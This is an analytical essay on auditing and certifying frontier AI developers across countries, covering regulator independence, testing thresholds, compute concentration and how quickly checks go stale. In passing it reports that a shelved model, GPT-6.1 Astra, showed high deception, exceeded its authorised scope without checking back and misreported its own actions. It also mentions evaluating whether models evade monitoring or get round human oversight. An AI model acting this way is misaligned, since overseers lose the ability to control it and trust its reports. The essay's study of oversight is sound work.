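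Since 2024, public auditors have come to look less independent and less well staffed than the proposal assumed. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Nothing suggests that this changed a test result, but a public body that is independent of developers may still be subject to political influence. Another government might reasonably hesitate to accept the center's findings about an American company. In Europe, the AI Office has 38 safety staff, far fewer than the hundreds Stein and colleagues had in mind.

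### The dispute over contact with METR

Outside auditors also depend on a company's employees to tell them what happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

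OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its own investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company gave no more specific public explanation.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and was given no further details. Balesni said he believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, said they had acted within the working norms of the time. They denied being the source of a leak to the press and warned that unclear rules would weaken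 "third-party accountability". The letter also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information was involved or which policy the researchers broke. A company can have good reasons to restrict what it tells an evaluator, since details of a security failure could help the next attacker. But if employees can lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator without outsiders knowing why, staff at any developer may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators. That would most harm audits at level 2 and above, which rely on staff interviews.

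Developers and auditors could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do with plant designs. The agreement could also protect employees who answer auditors' questions in good faith. Without that protection, even an auditor the company doesn't pay could receive only answers the company approves.

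### One developer and three markets

A fictional developer, Larch, is based in country A and also wants to sell its new model in countries B and C. All three require testing before release. Larch would like one certificate that all of them accept, which would need three separate kinds of recognition:

| What the certificate covers | Who checks it | Why B and C accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | A private certifier in A | The accreditors in all three countries have agreed to recognise one another's work |
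| Safety practices | An auditor that A's regulator has accredited | The three regulators have agreed on the auditor's access and independence |
| The model | A's public testing institute | The three institutes have agreed on the test, and B and C can repeat parts of it |

Only the first kind has a well-established international system. National accreditors can sign recognition arrangements through the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). But a signature by C's accreditor doesn't oblige C's AI regulator to admit a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries using one indicator for whether the national accreditor has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement, and separate indicators for cooperation between regulators, joint investigations, and market-access arrangements for AI services from abroad.

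Country A's institute makes 500 attempts to get Larch's model to help with a dangerous biological experiment, and 15 succeed, a rate of 3 percent. A allows up to 5 percent, B up to 4 percent and C only 1 percent. C can accept that the institute measured the rate correctly and still refuse the model. The countries have recognised each other's test results but not each other's decisions, so Larch can use the same test report in all three countries but may sell the model only in A and B.

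Larch might respond by adding a stricter filter for customers in C. But the filtered version is a different system, which A's institute has not tested, so somebody would have to test it before C could admit it.

The disagreement could instead be about the test. Suppose C's own testers find a new way round the model's defences and succeed in 40 of 500 attempts, or 8 percent. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference from A's result. This rate exceeds the limit in all three countries, so A and B have a reason to reopen their decisions even though C has no authority over them. The recognition agreement should therefore require C to share its evidence promptly and let the institutes test the same version together. Meanwhile, each country could keep its power to suspend sales.

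Larch would save time if each model needed only one test. Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers won't want to arrange access differently for each government or go through many evaluations that yield the same evidence. If Larch released four models a year, separate testing in three countries would mean twelve rounds.

Separate tests do have one advantage, which is that a second team may notice what the first one missed. If each institute had a 70 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, and their chances were independent, three institutes would find it with a probability of:

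1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup> = 0.973, or about 97 percent

In practice the benefit would be smaller, because institutes that use similar methods tend to miss the same things. A sensible compromise would be for all three countries to recognise one full test, and for B and C to then run short tests using their own methods.

### The missing pass mark

Real governments have not agreed on limits like those in the example. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they set a goal of defining when a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found that no universally accepted set of such thresholds existed.

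Developers have set their own rules, but these vary in quality. Twenty companies have promised to publish policies on severe risks and twelve have done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded such policies and gave one developer zero for numerical limits on its safeguards. That developer said it should deploy a system only if its safeguards had "proven effective in mitigating risks", but did not say how effective they had to be, so an auditor would find it hard to show that the developer had broken this promise.

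A pass mark is hard to set because it requires a judgement about harm as well as a test score. If a model helps with one in 50 requests to write spam, the public may hardly notice, but the same rate for requests about biological weapons could be intolerable. Nobody knows exactly how a test score translates into the chance of a real attack. Governments also disagree about how much risk to accept and which safeguards matter most.

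One reply is that certification can start before governments agree on limits. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Even if countries disagree on how much danger is acceptable, an auditor applying the testing rule could check whether a developer tested the version it released, published its methods and main results, and followed its own rule for stopping a release.

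Certifying developers against their own safety commitments is a reasonable way to begin, since a developer that skips its own tests would probably also ignore a common limit. It would also give outsiders evidence that they now mostly lack. But it could reward vague promises. If one developer says it will stop a release when more than 1 percent of attacks succeed, and another promises only "appropriate" safeguards, only the first, more careful company could clearly fail.

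A standard could prevent this by requiring every developer to publish a numerical limit before testing begins. The certificate would have to state that the limit was the developer's own, or customers might think a regulator had judged the model safe. Regulators could then compare the published limits and set a minimum, starting with the dangers that developers already largely agree on.

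## What changes when a few firms in a few states lead

Airlines, ships and banks number in the thousands and operate from nearly every country, so international bodies in those industries audit governments and leave them to oversee the firms. Only a handful of developers build the most capable AI models, and most of the largest are American. With so few developers, auditing states instead of firms would save an international body much less work than it does in those industries. It would also place a lot of trust in one or two governments that few others could risk punishing.

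### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five top developers use. It expresses this as the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, that would provide the same capacity.

| Developer | Home state | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
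| Google DeepMind | United States, through its parent | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | United States | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that chips equal to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the time, which would give them 38 percent. If newly sold chips took longer to install and the worldwide total was only 12 million, their share would be about half.

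Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

China is a distant second in hardware, but no other country comes close to it in training large models. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. Epoch AI cautions that the five developers with the most computing power don't necessarily have the best models. Its work on Chinese AI revenue covers six leading firms. Counting both groups, an international body checking the main developers in the two countries would have about eleven to visit.

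### When inspectors can visit everyone

Suppose an industry has 200 firms, one of which skips its safety tests, and an international body can afford to check ten. If it chooses them at random, the chance of picking the faulty firm is:

10 ÷ 200 = 0.05, or 5 percent

If one of 200 firms skipped its tests, a monitoring body choosing firms at random would have to check 190 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Sampling works better when a fault is common. If ten of the 200 firms skipped their tests, a random check of ten would find at least one such firm about 41 percent of the time. But one careless frontier developer could do a great deal of harm, so a method that misses rare faults is a poor fit. With only five developers, the body can check all of them and doesn't need to sample.

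State audits are a sensible answer to the sampling problem in a large industry. If the 200 firms are spread over ten countries, the international body can avoid 190 checks by auditing ten regulators, each of which checks 20 firms. Auditing the American and Chinese governments instead of their eleven developers would avoid only nine checks.

This comparison somewhat understates the work of checking firms, because a thorough audit of a frontier developer can take months. The total is still manageable. If each audit took ten people half a year, auditing all eleven developers annually would take 55 staff, well under half the number at the EU's AI Office.

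The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about national regulation. Commenting on a proposed American framework, it notes that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. It also warns that a testing requirement would have real force only if the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

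Even if auditors visit every developer, they may not test every model. If they can examine only some of a developer's release decisions, they are still relying on a sample.

### When the regulator depends on the firm

A government may go easy on a company that its economy or armed forces depend on. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, or about 3 percent of US GDP, and American companies are leading the construction. The US government also treats AI as a strategic asset. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the executive order on AI testing that President Trump signed in June, credits the country's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

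Boeing holds a similar place in American aviation, and the history of its 737 MAX shows how a respected national regulator can fail. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, which crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

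American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. By November 2016, a few months before it approved the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work that year, and 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

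Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China and the EU, reviewed the certification and reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. A year later the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. The committee also reported that after the first crash the FAA estimated there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

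None of this proves that the FAA set out to protect Boeing. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. But the two explanations are compatible, because a regulator that relies on a company's experts is easier to mislead and may be slower to confront the company.

ICAO's audit score did not reveal the problem. In its full audit in 2007, the United States scored about 91 percent, far above the world average. That audit was nearly ten years old when the FAA approved the 737 MAX, but a newer one might well have produced a similar score, because the FAA had detailed laws, trained inspectors and written procedures. It went wrong in how it applied them to one aircraft.

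Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after the second crash they acted without waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA still saw no reason to. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. After the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020, the EU took two more months to finish its own review, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

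These governments excluded one type of aircraft without declaring the FAA incompetent or banning American airlines. That was enough to protect their passengers and put pressure on Boeing.

### Who could exclude the United States or China

In June 2026 a frontier AI developer's own government cut off access to its models. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

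Officials feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending the model, replied that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Before the launch, it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators. A model could therefore lose its market overnight even after extensive outside testing.

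Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with officials on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

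Aerdts (2026) told the Dutch parliament in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* that the government had received no advance notice of the worldwide shutdown, and that Europe had no model comparable to Fable or Mythos. Aerdts added that a ban on any single model would do little direct harm to Dutch competitiveness, because enough good alternatives remained.

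An importing country can refuse one unsafe American model and use another. If it refused all of them because the American regulator had failed an audit, it would lose access to most frontier models at once. Small countries could not credibly threaten to do that. The EU's market is large enough for a ban to hurt American developers, but the EU's own companies would suffer too. Import bans on products designed with AI would also be difficult to enforce.

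Withholding chips would be a stronger sanction, but hardly anyone could use it against the United States. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could in theory cut off American buyers, but it would lose its best customers and antagonise the country it relies on most for its defence.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, with mixed results. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But it estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The controls show how hard it is to exclude a large rival completely, even for the country with the most control over the supply, although Washington did not design them to make China accept international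 checks.

Governments can put pressure on individual developers more easily than on states. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can then fix the model, and European users can switch to a competitor in the meantime, much as airlines flew other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded. The developer's home state may still retaliate, but it would be defending one product rather than its whole regulatory system.

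### A trial audit of three governments

An international auditor could learn a good deal about the United States, the EU and China without leaving the office. For the testing rule, the main facts in December 2026 are these:

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on testing before release | No federal duty; California requires published safety frameworks and reports | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk | Providers must assess many public services, mainly for harmful content |
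| Regulator | Commerce Department and its testing centre, with a White House task force | AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies |
| Staff | Spread across several bodies | 145 in the AI Office, 38 of them on AI safety | Spread across several bodies |
| Licence | None required by law | None | Registration of many public services |
| Inspection | Voluntary access to models | Right to evaluate models in certain cases | Right to inspect and to demand information about data and algorithms |
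| Penalties | Export-control orders and penalties; state fines | Fines, and orders to restrict or recall a model | Warnings, correction orders and suspension |

The United States does worst on paper. The voluntary framework under the June executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before the developer releases it to trusted partners. The order expressly avoids authorising any mandatory licence (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government's testing centre could build on its existing voluntary agreements with major developers. In September the administration added an agreement with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive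 order and industry accord*).

The White House has since become more demanding. Its Super Intelligence Force, a body for coordinating federal AI policy (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*), gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). But a task force's deadline is much weaker than a statute because the next administration could drop it.

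American states have gone further than Congress, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as Pillsbury notes. California's SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law does not set a test or a pass mark, but these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell state officials about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

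An auditor would also have to consider how likely these state laws are to survive. The federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier federal draft that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. But Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

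All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ a good deal:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The version introduced in July, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises, based its requirements on the size of the developer and included independent audits.
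- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the verification.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public release or internal use. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

An auditor could give the United States no credit for pending bills until Congress passes one. But if the auditor also graded results, as the FATF does, the United States would look much better. Its government has restricted one developer's models and delayed another's launch, so American developers know it is willing to act. Outsiders cannot tell, though, whether it acted on good evidence. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

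The EU's law is the best of the three, but it has gaps. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it gives developers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. By December, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to build much of a record.

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services. Officials may inspect providers, which must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Officials can suspend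 a service for serious violations.

China has numerical pass marks, which Western governments have not agreed on. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires at least 90 percent of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. But most of the risks the document lists concern what a model says, such as political content and discrimination, and few concern help with weapons. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

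If the auditor graded only laws and institutions, the EU would come first, China second and the United States last. Ranking them by the number of leading developers they have at home would nearly reverse that order. The EU would earn the best grade for supervising mostly foreign companies, and the United States would earn the worst even though its government has the closest access to the most capable models.

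A poor grade for the United States would still be useful, because it would show that the safeguards depend on agreements and orders that an administration can change at will. But it would provide almost no evidence about whether a particular American developer tests its models well.

### If the frontier spreads

The case against state audits weakens if many more firms can build dangerous models, and there are signs this could happen. At the end of 2025, organisations other than the five developers probably held more than half of the world's AI computing power. Aerdts wrote that open models, which anyone can download, were coming close to the most advanced ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

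Chinese open models are also popular. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* says that in May 2026 they handled about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This figure probably exaggerates their overall share, because many customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Wing VC is also an investor, so its figures deserve some caution.

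Suppose five developers can afford to train a model with a certain dangerous ability, and the cost of training it falls by two-thirds every year. After three years it would cost one twenty-seventh as much, and perhaps 200 firms in 30 countries could afford it. An international body that could check only ten firms would again have a 5 percent chance of finding the one that skipped its tests. Auditing the 30 countries' regulators would then be a much better use of its time.

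Epoch AI's projections, however, suggest that the leading firms' share of computing power could grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration, and the two companies may not find the money or chips to grow that fast.

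Both trends could continue together, with two or three companies pulling ahead while many others learn to build what was at the frontier a few years earlier. The best target for monitoring would then depend on the rule. An international body could check every developer directly if the rule covered only the most capable models of the day. A rule about any model that can help make a biological weapon would apply to more and more firms, and only national regulators could keep track of them all.

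State audits would do less about open models that are already public, since no regulator can recall the copies.

Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they could rent data centres there, much as shipowners choose a flag of convenience. This would be difficult for now, because most of the chips are in the United States and an American company remains subject to American law wherever it rents them. A new company with no American owners or staff would have more freedom. An international body that visited only the established developers might never hear of it, but the country where it rented chips could require it to register.

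### Powers that only governments have

A private certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but unlike a government, it can't order a company to stop. Anthropic disabled two models on the day it received the government's order, although it thought the order was a mistake. An international body would have that power only if states agreed by treaty to enforce its decisions. Direct checks on developers therefore need at least one government willing to act on a bad result, even where a state audit would save little work.

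Military AI depends even more on governments. According to Bove, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A certifier could have confirmed that Anthropic was following its own policy. But the department could still look for a more willing supplier or build a system itself, and only a rule that binds the state could prevent that.

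## Whether checks can keep up with new models

An international body that could visit every frontier developer would still find that the models had changed since its last visit. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. By the end of September the company had launched three more models and cancelled another, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

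| OpenAI model | Date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Late June | Limited release to vetted partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Released, at first to selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Week of 21 September | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Cancelled on 28 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Released |

The four launches that went ahead were six or seven weeks apart on average. Two months is therefore a cautious round figure for comparing the pace of releases with the pace of checks. If a check takes place every T months and a developer releases a model every r months, then:

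Releases per cycle = T ÷ r

Average age of the latest finding = T ÷ 2

The second formula holds because a finding is new on the day of the check and T months old just before the next one. The IMO originally planned to audit every member state in seven years, or 84 months. On that schedule, one developer would release 42 models between audits, and the latest finding would be three and a half years old on average. With yearly audits, the developer would release six models between audits, and the average age would be six months. If evaluators tested every release, the average age would be one month.

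| Check | Interval | Releases per cycle | Average age of latest finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit of a state, at the 2022–2024 pace | 16 years | 96 | 8 years |
| IMO audit of a state, 2027–2036 cycle | 9.5 years | 57 | 4 years 9 months |
| FATF evaluation of a country, current round | 6 years | 36 | 3 years |
| Management-system certificate | 3 years | 18 | 18 months |
| Yearly audit of a firm | 1 year | 6 | 6 months |
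| Test of every release | 2 months | 1 | 1 month |

These figures leave out the time it takes to write up a result. Six weeks of drafting hardly matters in a seven-year cycle, but it would raise the average age of a finding about the newest model from one month to two and a half months.

### What an old finding can still show

A three-year-old finding is misleading only if its subject has since changed. State audits examine laws, budgets and staff, which usually change more slowly than AI models. The average ICAO score rose by only about six points in the ten years to 2024, although individual states' scores often changed much more.

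AI policy is less settled than aviation policy. An audit of the United States completed in May 2026 would have missed the June order on testing, the August framework and the later deadline for developers to hire outside auditors.

A regulator's expertise can also become outdated even if its budget and staff stay the same. OpenAI's published safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers whether AI agents communicate with each other when they shouldn't and whether the model can evade monitoring. An inspector trained only to judge a chatbot's answers would struggle to assess those results. Developers also struggle to keep their own rules up to date. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that its safety rulebook was outdated and began rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

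Suppose half of what an audit records about a country's laws becomes outdated every ten years, and half of what it records about the regulator's skills every two years. The share still accurate after t years, when half becomes outdated every h years, is:

Share still accurate = 0.5<sup>t/h</sup>

After three and a half years, about 78 percent of the findings on laws would still be accurate, but only about 30 percent of those on skills. The rates behind these figures are invented, but a gap like this would be a reason to audit laws and skills separately. Auditors could review a country's laws every few years and test its regulator's staff every year, for example by having the staff evaluate a model that other experts have already examined.

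### When a model certificate lapses

Testing every release keeps findings current only if the model does not change between releases. A developer can train a released model further, connect it to new tools or replace its safety filters, and the original test results may no longer apply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under EU and Californian law, shows how a certificate could deal with this. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its safety report if it has reason to think the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new integrations that increase risk, and a serious incident.

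The company also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is considered similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If each release were more capable than the last and releases came two months apart, about half of reviews held on random dates would fall within a month of the next release and qualify for the last exception. If the company then cancelled that release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the old report would stay in place.

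A model can become more dangerous without its developer changing it, because users find better ways to prompt it or write better software around it. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it could do in real use. A certificate based on such a test should have an expiry date even if nobody alters the model.

### Models used only inside the company

A rule that requires testing before release doesn't cover a model that the developer never releases. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face involved such a model.

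OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, goes further and sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. During research the company is to contain models in sandboxes (closed test environments), and during internal use it is to test their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and monitor them closely.

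An outside check could follow the same stages, but internal models are harder to define than released ones. A developer may save thousands of versions during one training run, and most will never be used. A practical rule would require a check before staff first use a model for real tasks, or before it gets access to the internet or the company's code. The developer would have to keep a list of such uses, and an auditor would need a way to find missing entries, such as comparing the list with records of computing power.

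### Ways to keep checks up to date

The most direct remedy is continuous monitoring, which need not take more staff than yearly audits. The 55 people who could audit eleven developers once a year could instead work in permanent teams of five, one at each developer, and their findings would then be only days or weeks old.

The greater drawbacks of permanent inspectors are the risks to secrecy and independence. They would see far more of a developer's methods than occasional visitors, which would make them more attractive targets for spies. They might also grow close to the people they work beside every day. Rotating them would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

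A less demanding approach is to tie checks to specific events. METR notes that company safety policies already set times for evaluations, such as before release, during training and afterwards. Reaching a capability threshold can also prompt further checks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

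Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the new evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. By then it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. On 3 September it released Astra as its first model to reach the critical threshold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains this threshold as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

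An outside evaluator called in on 7 August would have had 27 days before the launch, which is enough for a fairly serious test and far quicker than any scheduled audit. But this trigger depended on OpenAI testing its own model and reporting the result. A less careful developer could avoid a check by testing badly. Under its framework, OpenAI has guarded against this by treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. An international standard could adopt the same rule, so that an inconclusive test would lead to more scrutiny. It could also use triggers that outsiders can observe, such as the computing power used in a training run, and make certificates expire on a set date even if nothing has triggered a check.

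Frequent triggers would be expensive if each one led to a full evaluation. Suppose a developer makes six releases and twelve smaller updates a year. Fully testing all of them would take 18 evaluations. If a light check costs a tenth as much and is enough for the updates, the total cost falls to that of 7.2 full evaluations (6 + 12 × 0.1). OpenAI's framework already allows for lighter evaluations after an update. The saving depends on the light check detecting when an apparently small update has made a large difference.

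Thresholds also work better if competitors share them, because a developer that stops to run tests may otherwise fall behind one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan under which developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The plan doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how to pass it.

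Incident reports can reopen a certificate when the tests missed something. They cost little, but they arrive after something has gone wrong. If every report automatically suspended a certificate, staff would have a reason to classify serious incidents as minor. It would be better to start a prompt review after each report, suspend the certificate only if the danger continues, and reserve the heaviest penalties for companies that hide incidents.

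### Changing the standard

Even a recent test is a poor one if it is based on an outdated standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls the ISO and IEC process "quite slow" and says committees typically revise standards every five years, although they can start sooner. A developer that released a model every two months would release 30 between revisions five years apart.

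Governments can avoid renegotiating a treaty each time AI models change by putting the lasting duty in the treaty and the details in an annex. ICAO's founding convention does this for aviation. Two-thirds of the ICAO Council can adopt an amendment to the technical annexes, and it takes effect, normally after at least three months, unless a majority of member states object. An AI treaty could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and leave the list of tests, the computing thresholds and any pass marks to a technical committee.

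Setting standards faster makes them less legitimate, because states become subject to rules they never voted for. The 2024 paper compares three groups that could write AI standards. It rates a group of like-minded governments, the signatories of a 2024 declaration in Seoul, as quick to respond but low in legitimacy. A group open to all countries would be legitimate but slow, and one built around the United States and China would be middling on both. The paper suggests letting the like-minded group set safety thresholds. That makes sense for rules that need frequent changes, but China might then refuse to apply the thresholds.

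Each state also has to put an adopted amendment into practice, and in aviation many are slow to do so. National AI laws could avoid some of this delay by referring to whichever version of the international annex is current.

Companies can change their own standards faster. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year and promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. An auditor certifying a developer against its own rules would therefore have to record which version applied to each model. Otherwise a company could loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change a month later.

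### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but internal testing raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

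*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported its own actions. Just 25 days earlier, OpenAI's *Safety Overview* had rated GPT-6 Astra better than an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Even if a certificate for GPT-6 Astra had been accurate, customers would have been wrong to assume that the next version was at least as safe.

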